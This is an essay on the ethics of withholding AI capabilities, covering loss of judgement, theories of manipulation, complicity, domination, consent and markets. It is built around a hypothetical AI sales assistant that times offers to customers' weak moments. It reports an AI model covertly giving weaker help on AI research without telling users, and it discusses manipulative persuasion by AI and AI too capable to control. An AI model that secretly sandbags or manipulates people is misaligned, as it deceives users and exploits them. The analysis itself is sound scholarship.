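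The stronger suggestion, that speech recognition would be used mainly for spying, looks wrong. Phones and computers now take dictation, deaf people read live captions, and office software writes up meetings. Nobody outside the NSA can compare these uses exactly with spying, because when and how often the agency transcribes calls is a well-guarded secret (The Intercept, 2015), and these reports are now eight to eleven years old. Lederberg was right to expect both the wiretapping and the relief from typing. A ban on using speech recognition for bulk interception would have taken nothing from deaf people, who would have lost a great deal if every laboratory had refused to work on the technology in 1976.

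This episode also does not settle whether computers damage judgement. Weizenbaum foresaw that a government would misuse a tool, but that does not show that the tool made anyone less wise.

### Jonas and the duty to limit one's own power

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued for caution more systematically in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979, English translation 1984). He argued that older ethics dealt mainly with neighbours and the near future, but modern technology affects people who are far away or not yet born. Like Ord after him, Jonas saw a gap between people's power and their judgement, and he thought it created a duty of restraint. He also thought technology gathers a momentum of its own, so he wanted society to gain control over its technological power.

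His best-known rule is that when forecasts about a major technology conflict, people should give more weight to the bad one. He argued that a large gamble can fail in many more ways than it can succeed. Technology also moves in larger steps than evolution, which makes its mistakes harder to survive, and each step makes the next harder to refuse. Above all, he held that nobody has the right to risk humanity's existence, or what makes people human, in the hope of an improvement. This is why methods of controlling behaviour worried him. Doctors might first use them to relieve patients, and society might then use them to make difficult people more convenient for everyone else.

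The standard objection is that the rule forbids too much, since someone can make a gloomy forecast about anything. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly argued against the precautionary principle on the grounds that inaction carries risks too. Suppose one expert predicts that an AI therapist will make lonely people dependent on it, and another predicts that some of them will die for lack of help without it. A rule that always favours the worst forecast gives the company no way to decide whether to release the therapist.

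Jonas can reply that he meant the rule for gambles with everything at stake and accepted ordinary risks. This limit excludes the trivial cases, but also most products. A clothes shop's AI sales assistant does not endanger humanity, even if it treats customers very badly. The rule would apply more strongly to a system that took over the political judgement of most of a country's voters, particularly if they could no longer tell that this had happened.

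### Judgement needs practice

The philosopher Shannon Vallor explains how a tool could weaken someone's judgement, which Weizenbaum and Jonas say little about. In her work on moral deskilling and her book *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), she draws on Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just things, much as builders learn by building. A daughter who looks after her elderly father becomes patient by losing her temper, regretting it and doing better the next day. A robot that took over all the care might look after him well, but she would miss the practice. Vallor does not think this is inevitable. A robot that did the heavy lifting could leave the daughter more time and energy to talk to her father, which might make her better at caring.

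Tools can also prevent people from learning a skill in the first place. Ess (2025), a retired professor of ethics at the University of Oslo, calls this "no-skilling" and distinguishes it from deskilling, the loss of a skill already learned. For example, an experienced manager who lets software choose new staff may get worse at choosing them, while a trainee who has only ever approved the software's choices has never learned how. Ess expects both problems to get worse as AI spreads, though this is a forecast rather than a measured result.

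Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman developed the most explicit version of the argument in *AI and Phronesis* (2022). It can be set out as follows:

1. People flourish by using their reason well, and practical wisdom is a central part of this.
2. They acquire and keep practical wisdom by making judgements, which means weighing the details of particular cases.
3. Many of their chances to do so come at work, when they decide whom to hire, whether to approve a loan or how severely to punish someone.
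4. AI is taking over more and more of these decisions.
5. People will not get enough practice elsewhere to make up for it.
6. AI will therefore weaken their practical wisdom and make their lives worse.

The argument applies even if AI makes good decisions. Eisikovits and Feldman expect AI to become fairer and more efficient than people at many of these tasks. Tsai and Ku, who find their argument convincing, consider an AI with no technical faults.

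Eisikovits and Feldman illustrate the loss with the story of Lois Forer, a Pennsylvania judge. A man who had lost his job panicked about feeding his family and robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. Forer gave him less than the minimum sentence and let him work during the day and return to jail at night. He served his time and found a new job, but the prosecution appealed and a higher court insisted on the minimum. Forer imposed it and resigned. The story shows how miserable a good judge can be when she has to follow a rule instead of her own judgement, but it doesn't show that her judgement got worse, since she still had it when she resigned.

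The fifth premise is the most doubtful, because people might practise judgement with their families, in voluntary work or in new jobs. Eisikovits and Feldman reply that the loss is happening now while the replacement is hypothetical, and that people with more leisure may simply become passive. They may be right, but they are guessing how people will behave. Experiments on skill loss can test part of this, but checking whether someone can still spot a tumour on a scan does not measure whether she has become less wise.

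Yang's *Against Moral Deference* (2026) disputes a different assumption, that people will defer to the machine at all. Yang argues that even a very advanced artificial moral agent could not bear responsibility for its decisions, because it would lack the feelings people need to see what matters morally. Humans would remain accountable and so have a reason to keep deliberating, and working with the machine could even improve their judgement. Accountability is a good reason to stay involved, but Weizenbaum's officials had the same reason and deferred anyway. Yang's conclusion depends on institutions that actually hold people to account.

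### From weaker judgement to withholding

Eisikovits and Feldman ask for closer moral scrutiny of AI, but they do not ask companies to withhold it. Even if a tool can weaken judgement, it takes much more argument to show that nobody should sell it. Few people think shops should refuse to sell calculators or satellite navigation, though calculators have probably made many people worse at long division and satellite navigation lets drivers cross a city without learning their way around it.

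The same can hold for decisions that call for judgement. Suppose that a loan officer working alone makes 10 mistakes in every 100 decisions, and a program makes 2. A practised officer who checks the program's work catches half its mistakes, leaving 1. After some years of simply approving the program's decisions, the officer catches only a tenth of its mistakes, leaving 1.8. (This ignores cases where the officer wrongly overrules the program.) The lost skill adds 0.8 mistakes per 100 decisions, but borrowers and the bank are still far better off than they were without the program. If mistakes are all that matters, the bank should keep the program and keep its officers in practice.

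It could do so by having them decide some cases before they see the program's answer. In 1976 Buchanan similarly suggested that programs should show their reasoning and let users question their assumptions, so that a competent manager could understand a decision and overrule it. Redesign is usually better than withholding because it keeps the benefit, but it works less well when customers buy the product to avoid thinking. For example, an assistant might ask someone what she thinks of her friend's behaviour before offering its own view, but she gets practice only if she answers.

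The case for withholding is stronger when people need the lost ability to notice that something has gone wrong. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, and a driver knows whether she has arrived. Someone who lets software decide which friends to keep has no such clear outcome to check, so she has to judge the result with the ability she has stopped using. Weizenbaum's contrast between Mathlab and the Pentagon's systems is relevant because a calculator's user can check a sum by another method, even if she rarely does.

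The harm also depends on how many people lose the ability and whether they could get it back. A bank whose officers lose their skill can hire others, but if every bank automates at once and no one trains new officers, there may be nobody left to hire or to teach the skill. Children are a particular concern because they may never learn a skill and cannot give informed consent to going without it. A company could respond by withholding a tool from schools while selling it to adults.

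Some abilities also matter apart from their results. Most people would be happy never to do long division again, but many would not want software to choose whom they marry, even if its couples stayed together longer. For them, making that choice is part of living their own life. This is the best reason for refusing to sell a tool that takes over such decisions entirely. It is a weaker reason for withholding a tool that only gives advice, and weaker still when an adult knows what she is giving up and wants to buy the tool anyway.

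## The argument that manipulation wrongs people even when it does no other harm

Suppose the woman who bought a coat at three in the morning likes it and can afford it, and her judgment is as good as ever the next day. The clothes shop's AI sales assistant has neither harmed her nor made her less wise. If she then learns that the software had waited for a night when she could not sleep, she may still feel that the shop wronged her. Philosophers who agree with her usually appeal to her autonomy, though they disagree about what autonomy requires.

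### What autonomy requires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker can want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. This idea led to an account of autonomy in which people govern themselves when they are moved by desires they endorse on reflection. A woman who wants a coat passes this test if she is glad to want it. But so would a man whose AI companion had spent a year slowly changing what he approves of. Gerald Dworkin therefore added that a person's reflection must itself be free of influences such as manipulation and deception. This excludes the companion's influence, but if autonomy is partly defined as freedom from manipulation, it is circular to explain manipulation in terms of autonomy.

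In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that autonomy requires the mental abilities to plan a life, an adequate range of options, and independence from other people's coercion and manipulation. Someone trapped in a pit who can choose only when to eat and sleep lacks adequate options, however clearly he thinks. The sales assistant removes no options, since the woman can buy a different coat or none, but it threatens her independence because manipulation, in Raz's words, "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Stocking more coats therefore would not answer her complaint. A home device that reads out a single answer to every question has the opposite fault, since it may narrow people's options without manipulating anyone.

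Relational accounts of autonomy, such as those in Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's *Relational Autonomy* (2000), start from the fact that people learn from others how to govern themselves and need some trust in their own judgement to do it. On these accounts, taking advice is compatible with autonomy, even when it comes from a machine. But an AI companion that kept telling a lonely man that his friends did not understand him could damage his autonomy without distorting any single choice. The risk is greater because people can experience generative AI as if it were human, as Klenk argues in *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025).

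### Four theories of manipulation

Most people would probably call the sales assistant manipulative. The leading theories disagree about why, and some versions imply that it is not manipulative. This matters to a supplier because each theory suggests a different fix for the product.

One theory is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this describes a subliminal message that makes someone buy a drink without any thought, if such messages worked. It does not describe the woman, who was tired but still looked at the coat and considered the price. It also leaves out nagging and guilt trips, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out. If the theory is widened to cover all non-rational influence, it includes the assistant, but also graphic smoking warnings and a candidate who dresses up for a job interview.

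Massimo Renzo offers a more careful version. He thinks manipulators use their target's reasoning instead of bypassing it. They deliberately interfere with her efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she does either the wrong thing or the right thing for the wrong reason. This fits the case of the sales assistant, where the woman may have had a good reason to buy the coat but bought it because she was exhausted.

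Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. It typically works by exploiting weaknesses in how they make decisions. This definition also fits the assistant, since the woman isn't told why the offer arrived when it did. But on this theory, the supplier could fix the product by adding a prominent notice that the shop sends offers when customers are most likely to say yes. The influence would no longer be hidden from anyone who read the notice, but it might work just as well.

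In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021), a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, thinks that people can be manipulated even when they know it is happening. He imagines Zaire, an expert in online marketing who sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why the adverts are appearing and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her plan not to have children. If awareness cancelled manipulation, whether a shop had manipulated a customer could depend on whether she had happened to read an article about its software. Governments might then also settle for teaching shoppers to spot tricks, which is easier than stopping the shops.

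Defenders of the hidden-influence theory can reply that Zaire knows someone is trying to sway her and can allow for it, as she would with any other temptation. This reply is more convincing when applied to a marketing expert at midday than to a customer who has been awake all night.

A third theory treats manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them, for instance by causing a false belief or undue guilt. The assistant tells no lies and did not keep the woman awake, so it seems innocent on this theory. Michael Cholbi's work suggests a way to count its conduct as manipulation, because people whose self-control has worn down may form intentions that do not reflect their considered values.

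Trickery also requires someone who intends to trick. If the makers had told the software only to raise sales, and it learned by trial and error that sleepless customers buy more, nobody would have intended to trick them. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) describes a similar process on websites, where tools test several designs on visitors and automatically adopt whichever performs best. That design may be manipulative even though nobody chose it.

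Klenk's own theory avoids this problem. On this theory, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something and uses a method to bring that about, without regard for whether the method reveals any reasons the person has to do, think or feel it. The assistant chose three in the morning because offers sell better then, and it would have chosen the same hour for a coat she had no use for. No human needs to have planned this. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation*, a short statement of the theory, explains that a website design can have the function of producing a certain behaviour even if nobody intended it.

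The table applies the four theories to the original assistant and to two variants.

| Theory | Assistant as described | With a clear notice about the timing | If the software found the timing by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |
| Hidden influence | Manipulative | Probably not | Doubtful, since nobody meant to hide anything |
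| Trickery | Only if exploiting tiredness is a trick | Only if exploiting tiredness is a trick | Not manipulative |
| Indifference to reasons | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |

The last column matters for AI because a developer can give a system a sales target and never learn how the system meets it. Only Klenk's theory clearly covers that case, but it also covers parents who get a small child into a coat by whatever means work. Klenk accepts this and does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition, so a supplier could admit that its assistant manipulates people and ask why that is wrong.

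### What is wrong with it

Harm makes manipulation worse, but few philosophers think it fully explains why manipulation is wrong. People object to being manipulated even for their own benefit, and they would have no grounds to object if harm were the only thing wrong with it.

The usual explanation of why manipulation wrongs people is that it undermines their autonomy. Sarah Buss objects that the manipulator normally relies on the target to make her own choice, so he has not taken it away. She also argues that a self-governing person would not reject all manipulation, since falling in love often involves a good deal of it. Defenders of the autonomy explanation can answer that false beliefs and pressure make people worse at achieving the aims they have chosen. They can also say that the manipulation people welcome in courtship is not the wrongful kind. The second answer seems right, but it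 requires some other way to tell which kind is wrongful.

A better explanation of the wrong in the coat case may be that the shop used the woman. Claudia Mills writes that manipulators care about reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason works as well as a good one. Renzo develops this into a version of Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. The shop needs the woman to think about the coat and decide, and it arranges for her thinking to serve the shop's ends. On this view, her complaint is justified even if she likes the coat. The explanation still allows a friend to appeal to someone's feelings to help her see something true.

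Sophie Gibert doubts that manipulation is wrong in itself, and argues that when it is wrong, it always violates some other right. In the shop's case, this might be customers' right over how it uses what they tell it. The man who had quarrelled with his son may have mentioned the quarrel only to explain why he was returning a jacket late. If Gibert is correct, a shop that got proper permission to use such remarks might do nothing wrong, and the supplier could fix the product by changing how it handles data.

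On most of these views the wrong is *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an act but can be outweighed. When the manipulation sells one coat, the wrong is also fairly small. People manipulate each other every day, and nobody proposes closing a shop because a salesperson flattered a customer. The case for withholding the software depends on what changes when a company sells the ability to do this to everyone.

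### Complicity

The supplier never writes to the woman. It sells software to the shop, and the shop uses it on her. The simplest argument against selling the software is that this makes the supplier an accomplice:

1. Exploiting people's weak moments to sell them things wrongs them.
2. Shops that buy the assistant will foreseeably do this, because it is what the assistant is for.
3. Knowingly supplying the means for a wrong, when that wrong is the product's purpose, makes the supplier share responsibility for it.
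4. The supplier therefore has a moral reason not to sell, even if every sale is profitable and legal.

Foreseeing misuse is not enough to make a supplier responsible for it, since every email company knows that some customers will send scams. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin assess complicity by several factors, including how bad the main wrong is, how much the accomplice contributes and how far the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose. An email company contributes a little to many scams and does not want them to succeed. The assistant's supplier contributes nearly everything to the manipulation and wants the shop to sell more by it, perhaps because the supplier takes a share of the revenue. A developer of a general language model falls somewhere in between. Its responsibility depends on how much of the use is manipulative and whether it has tried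 to prevent that.

The supplier's contribution grows with scale. If 500 shops with 20,000 customers each install the software, the supplier has a part in how ten million people are treated, while each shop answers only for its own customers. A human salesman who exploited tired people would have to find them one at a time, and he might feel ashamed. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against manipulation than we ordinarily apply to people. This seems reasonable because a few companies' design decisions can affect so many conversations.

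A supplier is more directly involved in wronging customers when its AI assistant tailors the manipulation to each of them. A printer who produces a misleading leaflet leaves someone else to decide who receives it. The assistant itself detects that one customer is vulnerable when she cannot sleep and another after a quarrel, and the shopkeeper using it may never know. The supplier may therefore be more than an accomplice, since its software makes the decisions that customers would most resent.

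Secrecy makes matters worse by keeping people from stopping the manipulation. A customer cannot avoid or report something she does not know about, and a shopkeeper who sees only a sales chart has no reason to feel uneasy. The supplier may be the only one able to know what the software does.

### Power that nobody uses

The complicity argument applies only if somebody uses the product, but an argument from domination applies even before then. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree when someone else has the power to interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never does. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The slave may do as he likes for years, but only because the master allows it, and he has good reason to keep the master happy.

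Pettit counts manipulation as a form of interference, so the argument extends to AI. Suppose a company runs an assistant that a hundred million people consult every day, and its engineers find a setting that reliably shifts users' opinions without their noticing. The company leaves the setting off. If no court, regulator or user could stop the company from turning it on, those hundred million people form their own opinions only because the company allows it. The company would still have this power if it declined to sell the setting to advertisers. To give up the power, it would have to dismantle the setting or put it under someone else's control.

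Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. A few strong neighbours could lock almost anyone in their house tomorrow, and that alone does not make them unfree. This is a good objection to treating every unused power alike, but it is weaker when a power is easy to use and its use is hard to detect. The neighbours would have to agree on a plan and would probably go to prison, while the company would only have to change a setting.

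A single clothes shop hardly dominates anyone, because its customers can shop elsewhere. Scale makes leaving harder, since a person cannot easily avoid a system built into her phone, her workplace and her bank. Tailoring messages to each person prevents people from comparing notes. Everyone who walks past a dishonest poster sees the same poster, and somebody can complain about it, but ten million people who each receive a different message may never discover that they have anything in common. Secrecy has the most direct effect, because people cannot restrain a power they cannot detect.

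Pettit objects to uncontrolled power. In his view, a state that answers properly to its citizens can interfere with them without dominating them. The argument therefore does not rule out a persuasive system altogether, and independent inspectors with the authority to shut the system down would meet much of the objection. For the sales assistant, inspection would address the domination but not the complicity, because inspectors would find the product doing what the supplier advertised.

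### Consent

The supplier might say that the customers agreed, and consent can turn manipulation into a service. A man trying to stop smoking may ask an app to frighten or shame him when he is most likely to give in. He knows what the app will do, chose its purpose and can delete it.

The shop's customers have usually accepted only some terms and conditions, which is much weaker consent than the smoker's. To consent as he did, the woman would have to know that the assistant times offers to her weak moments, be able to refuse and still buy clothes, be able to withdraw later, and make her decision outside those moments. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation invalidates a patient's consent, and by the same reasoning an assistant could not obtain valid permission by asking at three in the morning. A shop that met all these conditions would have a good defence, but probably few customers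 would agree. The assistant's timing also mainly benefits the shop, whereas the smoker gains something from his app's pressure.

The Rathenau Instituut's *AI and manipulation* quotes a warning that people increasingly cannot opt out of being analysed, particularly with voice-activated devices at home.

Many people seem to give autonomy little weight when they choose AI products, but this does not amount to permission to manipulate them. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between medical, financial and educational AI systems that differed on eleven ethical principles. The largest group, 47 per cent, showed no specific preference for any principle except responsibility, so freedom and autonomy made no clear difference to their choices. However, the participants were comparing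 general descriptions of products, and nobody asked them whether a shop may exploit their sleeplessness. Carroll and colleagues themselves interpret the result as deference to regulators, and people who leave ethics to regulators have not agreed to everything that regulators have failed to forbid.

Consent also covers only the person who gives it. A voter who happily lets an AI system steer her opinions cannot consent for neighbours who must live under the government she helps elect.

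### Advertising and nudges

Societies tolerate a lot of influence that is not rational argument. Advertisers link cigarettes to rugged cowboys, and cafeteria managers put fruit at eye level to nudge people into eating it. If these are acceptable, it is unclear why a well-timed offer would be wrong.

Advertising may be tolerable partly because it does not work very well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Michael Phillips, who concluded in 1997 from a large body of evidence that some advertising is manipulative but that critics greatly overestimate its power. This defence gets weaker as the tools improve. Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI-generated content matched human-written content in influence experiments. An AI system could also target people when they are tired, whereas a billboard shows everyone the same picture.

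Defenders of nudges add that some influence is unavoidable. Something has to be at eye level, and a surgeon has to describe an operation in terms of either survival or death, although patients are more likely to agree when they hear "90 per cent survive" than "10 per cent die". The Encyclopedia answers with the example of Jones, who cannot avoid bumping into people on a crowded underground train on his way to a job interview. This does not entitle him to deliberately bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, a shop has to send an offer at some hour, but it is not entitled to pick the hour when a customer is weakest.

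Whether people tolerate a practice is also a poor guide to whether it is right. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, noted that states heavily regulated gambling and addictive substances but not online manipulation, although much of the gambling industry relies on manipulation. The EU has since banned some manipulative uses of AI. Someone who notices that the assistant resembles certain adverts can reasonably conclude that those adverts are wrong too.

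### Good causes

Some manipulation seems justified. If an interrogator can trick a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, very few people would want him to hold back. The case is harder when a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. The friend supports the woman's own choice, but it would have been better to help her without manipulation. Renzo thinks this is because the friend still imposes a goal on her, even though the goal is her own success.

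These exceptions do little to justify selling a manipulative system. The interrogator and the friend each face one emergency, know the person involved and have run out of better methods. A supplier sells to buyers it hardly knows, for purposes it cannot check, and most of those buyers will think their cause is good. The exceptions might justify a very restricted release, such as lending a tool to a police force under a judge's supervision.

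*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligent AI will kill humanity if anyone builds it. Years ago, senior figures in AI suggested to them that a system with strong rhetorical skills could persuade the world's politicians to ban dangerous AI development. Although they believe everyone's survival is at stake, they reject the plan in an online supplement to the book, *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, and their first objection is ethical. A sufficiently persuasive AI could convince almost anyone of almost anything, and they dislike the idea of using it to spread their own conclusions.

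They recommend informing lawmakers honestly and report that people in Washington have been surprisingly receptive. They also argue that if good arguments are enough to persuade world leaders, people can present those arguments now, but if persuasion takes much more than that, an AI that can do it has a dangerous ability. They ask who would volunteer to meet such an AI after watching one leader come out of the room with completely different views.

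Their refusal carries some weight, since people who expect extinction have as strong a motive as anyone could have for making an exception. But they gave up little by refusing, because they also think the plan would fail. In their view, an AI able to manipulate people so well would be too capable to control. They say only that such extreme measures are not obviously necessary, which leaves open what they would do if honest persuasion had failed and the AI were safe. Their position is therefore compatible with treating manipulation as a wrong that a great enough emergency could justify.

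The dilemma also omits a possibility. An AI system might persuade politicians better than people do by explaining the same good arguments more clearly and patiently answering every question. No one can do this as well now, but it need not involve manipulation.

### True arguments that work as well as tricks

If a true argument can change as many minds as a trick, effectiveness cannot be what makes influence wrong. People also cannot reliably identify manipulation from the words alone. Klenk gives the example of "you promised to give it to me!", which may be part of a guilt trip or a fair reminder.

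A more useful question is whether a system is less persuasive when its claims are false. In an invented example, 40 per cent of people believe a claim before they talk to one of two systems. If the claim is true, 60 per cent believe it after talking to either system. If a similar claim is false, belief rises to 58 per cent with the first system but only 42 per cent with the second. The first system is almost as persuasive about false claims as true ones, so its listeners' reasoning hardly protects them. A developer could run this comparison before release. A shop could similarly check whether its assistant ever tells a customer that her old coat is fine and she doesn't need a new one.

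The test is incomplete, because a system can mislead people by choosing which truths to mention. A company that decided which arguments a hundred million people heard would also have the kind of power Pettit objects to, even if every argument was sound. Its users would need some way to find out how it chose them and to challenge the choice.

Persuasiveness alone is therefore no reason to withhold a capability. A tutor wrongs nobody by taking students through the measurements and convincing them that the Earth is warming, however many it convinces. The argument applies to influence that is covert, exploits people's weaknesses or is accountable to nobody outside the company. It is strongest when all three are true, as with the sales assistant.

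## The case for selling what people choose to buy

People who oppose withholding AI capabilities believe that adults may run their own lives, and that a company needs a much better reason than disapproval to keep something useful from them. For example, a seventy-year-old widower might pay a monthly fee for an AI companion, knowing it is software, because he likes talking to it about football in the evenings. He would resent a company that refused to sell it to him because it thought he should join a club instead, and opponents of withholding think he would be right to.

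### The buyer's freedom

John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of this view in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that people do not answer to society for conduct that concerns only themselves. Others may advise them, argue with them or avoid them, but may not force them to change. Mill accepted paternalism, which means overriding someone's choice for their own good, for children but hardly ever for adults. He thought a person's voluntary choice was evidence that they found the thing desirable, or at least endurable. People deciding whether to buy an AI product also know their own lives better than the company selling it does.

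Mill treated selling as a social act, which society may regulate. But he thought a law that makes a product hard to get wrongs the buyer rather than the seller. His examples included restrictions on poisons and China's ban on importing opium.

Economists add that people rarely trade unless both sides expect to gain, so a sale that both want is presumably good. The philosopher Debra Satz quotes Milton Friedman's version of this claim in *Noxious Markets*. His version applies only if the exchange is "bilaterally voluntary and informed".

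Mill's argument applies more to governments than to companies. A supplier that declines to sell the companion forces nobody to do anything, and Mill allowed people to respond by keeping away. Some libertarians accept this. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is Best Left to Researchers*, a 2019 article on Libertarianism.org, defended OpenAI's right to withhold GPT-2 while doubting that policymakers could make such decisions well. However, if three or four companies make all the best models and all refuse, the widower has about as little choice as he would under a ban.

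### Tools with many uses

Mill wrote that if people used poisons only for murder, the state could rightly forbid anyone to make or sell them. But people also want poisons for useful purposes, and a ban would stop them as well as murderers. He preferred a warning label and a register in which the seller recorded the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose. He also warned that governments easily abuse their power to prevent crime, since almost any freedom makes some offence easier.

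The same reasoning applies to a language model that can write a charity's appeal or a fraudster's email. On this view, the fraudster is the wrongdoer, and the developer should not withhold the model from the charity because of what he does. Lederberg similarly doubted that the risk of government wiretapping was a good reason to give up speech recognition.

This argument defends general-purpose models well but the clothes shop's AI sales assistant poorly, because the assistant is like a poison that is useful only for murder. At most, the argument supports sharing the research behind the assistant, which banks could use to protect their customers. Mill's register also works only if somebody discovers the crime, which is harder with manipulation than with poisoning because there is no body and the shopper may never find out that anything happened.

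### Benefits that nobody sees

Withholding a useful product also hurts people, though they are hard to identify. The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski give the example of kidneys in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. When they wrote, about 100,000 Americans were waiting for a transplant, and most would never get one. Brennan and Jaworski think that a legal market could solve the shortage and that the main obstacle is other people's disgust at the idea. News reports do not attribute deaths on the waiting list to that disgust.

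AI has similar cases. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) mentions bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

Suppose that an AI counsellor would help 50,000 people and leave 500 worse off. If the company releases it, the 500 can complain, sue and talk to reporters, but if the company withholds it, the 50,000 never learn what they missed. A company that mainly fears bad publicity will therefore withhold too much. A fair decision has to count both groups and consider how much each is affected, because the harm to the 500 might be far worse than the help to the others is good. The argument for release is weaker for an AI sales assistant, because the main benefit lost by withholding it is the shop's extra income.

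### Who keeps a withheld capability

Another objection is that restricted release leaves a capability with its developer, the government and a few chosen partners. In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht criticises American officials for giving only "select groups of trusted partners" access to the most advanced models and for shifting control of AI policy to intelligence agencies. He does not think these moves are malicious, and officials often partly reverse them, but he sees a constant drift towards controlled information and consolidated power.

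Anthropic gave critics a clearer example in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model would deliberately give weaker help with cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that the company was letting itself use its best model for such research while sabotaging others who tried, so that "power imbalance increases". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the limits would hinder people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

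Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible but did not remove them. These critics attacked the hidden limits, not the company's earlier decision to give Mythos only to selected partners. Still, Howard's complaint applies to any restriction a developer does not impose on itself.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) criticises the partner-only release, arguing that limiting access concentrates power and draws money and attention away from repairing vulnerable software. It cites an estimate that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by only six to nine months, so the restriction could not protect anyone for long. It concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but warns that less well-meaning companies could exploit the precedent.

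Moral reasons for withholding a capability can also be good for business. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* finds the cautious release of Mythos justified and accepts that Anthropic sincerely believes its safety arguments. But it notes that the company also gave safety as the reason for keeping all customers' Fable data for 30 days, and that such data would be very valuable for training. Anthropic's sincerity is not very reassuring, because people who are sure of their good intentions may be less likely to question a policy that also makes them richer.

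The objection does not apply to a decision not to build the tool at all, because then nobody has it. Selling a capability to everyone also does not always spread power evenly. A hospital can use a hacking model to find flaws in its own systems, so wider access helps potential victims defend themselves. But a shopper could do nothing with her own copy of the sales assistant, and selling it to every shop would give every shop power over her.

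### Resilience instead of restriction

Kapoor and colleagues reject two common responses to AI. One treats superintelligence as a force that will transform society whatever institutions do, and some critics who believe this focus on slowing the technology down. The other treats existing institutions as fixed and tries to make AI fit them. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to change society profoundly, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what the models can do. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of them published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which were "normal" technologies but had major effects.

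They want to reform institutions and put much more effort into resilience, roughly society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protections that do not depend on keeping those models from people. They accept that slowing change can gain valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

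This implies that withholding is at best a temporary measure, and worthwhile only if somebody uses the time to build resilience. For the sales assistant, that might mean letting customers cancel anything they bought at night and giving regulators enough staff to inspect shops' software. Such measures would work whichever company supplied the software, which is an advantage over one supplier's refusal. But a right to cancel helps the woman who bought the coat only if she regrets buying it. It does not answer the complaint that the shop used her, so the supplier still has a reason not to take part. Kapoor and colleagues do not discuss products that are inherently wrong to offer, and a supplier could accept everything they recommend and still refuse to sell this one.

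### Whether money makes a difference

Brennan and Jaworski defend markets by arguing that people may do for money anything they may do for free. Nobody may sell slaves because nobody may own them, and giving one away would be just as wrong. They argue that most other objections concern how people sell a thing, not whether they may sell it. If buying a kidney from a reckless, uninformed person is wrong, the answer is to buy from a careful, informed one.

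Brennan and Jaworski (2021) say in *If you can do it for free* that if something is permissible to give away, there is some realistic way of organising its sale that is also permissible. One can accept this and still condemn many actual sales. Critics can refute the principle by finding something that is permissible to give away but wrong to sell however anyone designs the market.

Satz thinks some markets can be objectionable even when they are efficient. She gives four marks of what she calls a noxious market:

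- **Weak agency.** Some of the people involved know too little about the deal or its consequences, or it affects people who had no say in it.
- **Vulnerability.** One side needs the deal so badly that it will accept almost any terms.
- **Harm to individuals.** The market leaves participants or others extremely badly off.
- **Harm to society.** The market undermines people's standing as equals, for instance as citizens of a democracy.

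In *Satz’ Account of Noxious Markets*, dhicks (2013) points out that a high score on one mark can be enough to make a market noxious, though the marks are rough guides and not a strict definition. Different marks also call for different remedies. Better information may fix weak agency, and redistributing income may reduce vulnerability. Satz reserves bans mainly for markets that prevent people from dealing with each other as equals. In a later essay, *Democracy & “Noxious” Markets* (2023), she warns that a ban can drive a trade underground.

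Satz's best example is a market in votes. A person who doesn't care about an election could sell a vote to someone who does, and both would be happier. Satz thinks this would be wrong even if every trader were well informed and equally powerful, because a vote is part of how citizens govern themselves together and not purely the voter's own property.

### A companion and a persuasion service

The table uses Satz's marks to rate an AI companion sold to lonely adults and a service that political campaigns hire to change voters' minds in private conversations. The ratings are judgements about typical versions of each product, not Satz's findings.

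| Mark | AI companion | Political persuasion service |
|---|---|---|
| Weak agency | Moderate: buyers cannot easily foresee how a year of use will change them | High: voters are not party to the sale and may not know about it |
| Vulnerability | High: lonely people may accept poor terms | Low for campaigns, but high for voters if the service targets their weaknesses |
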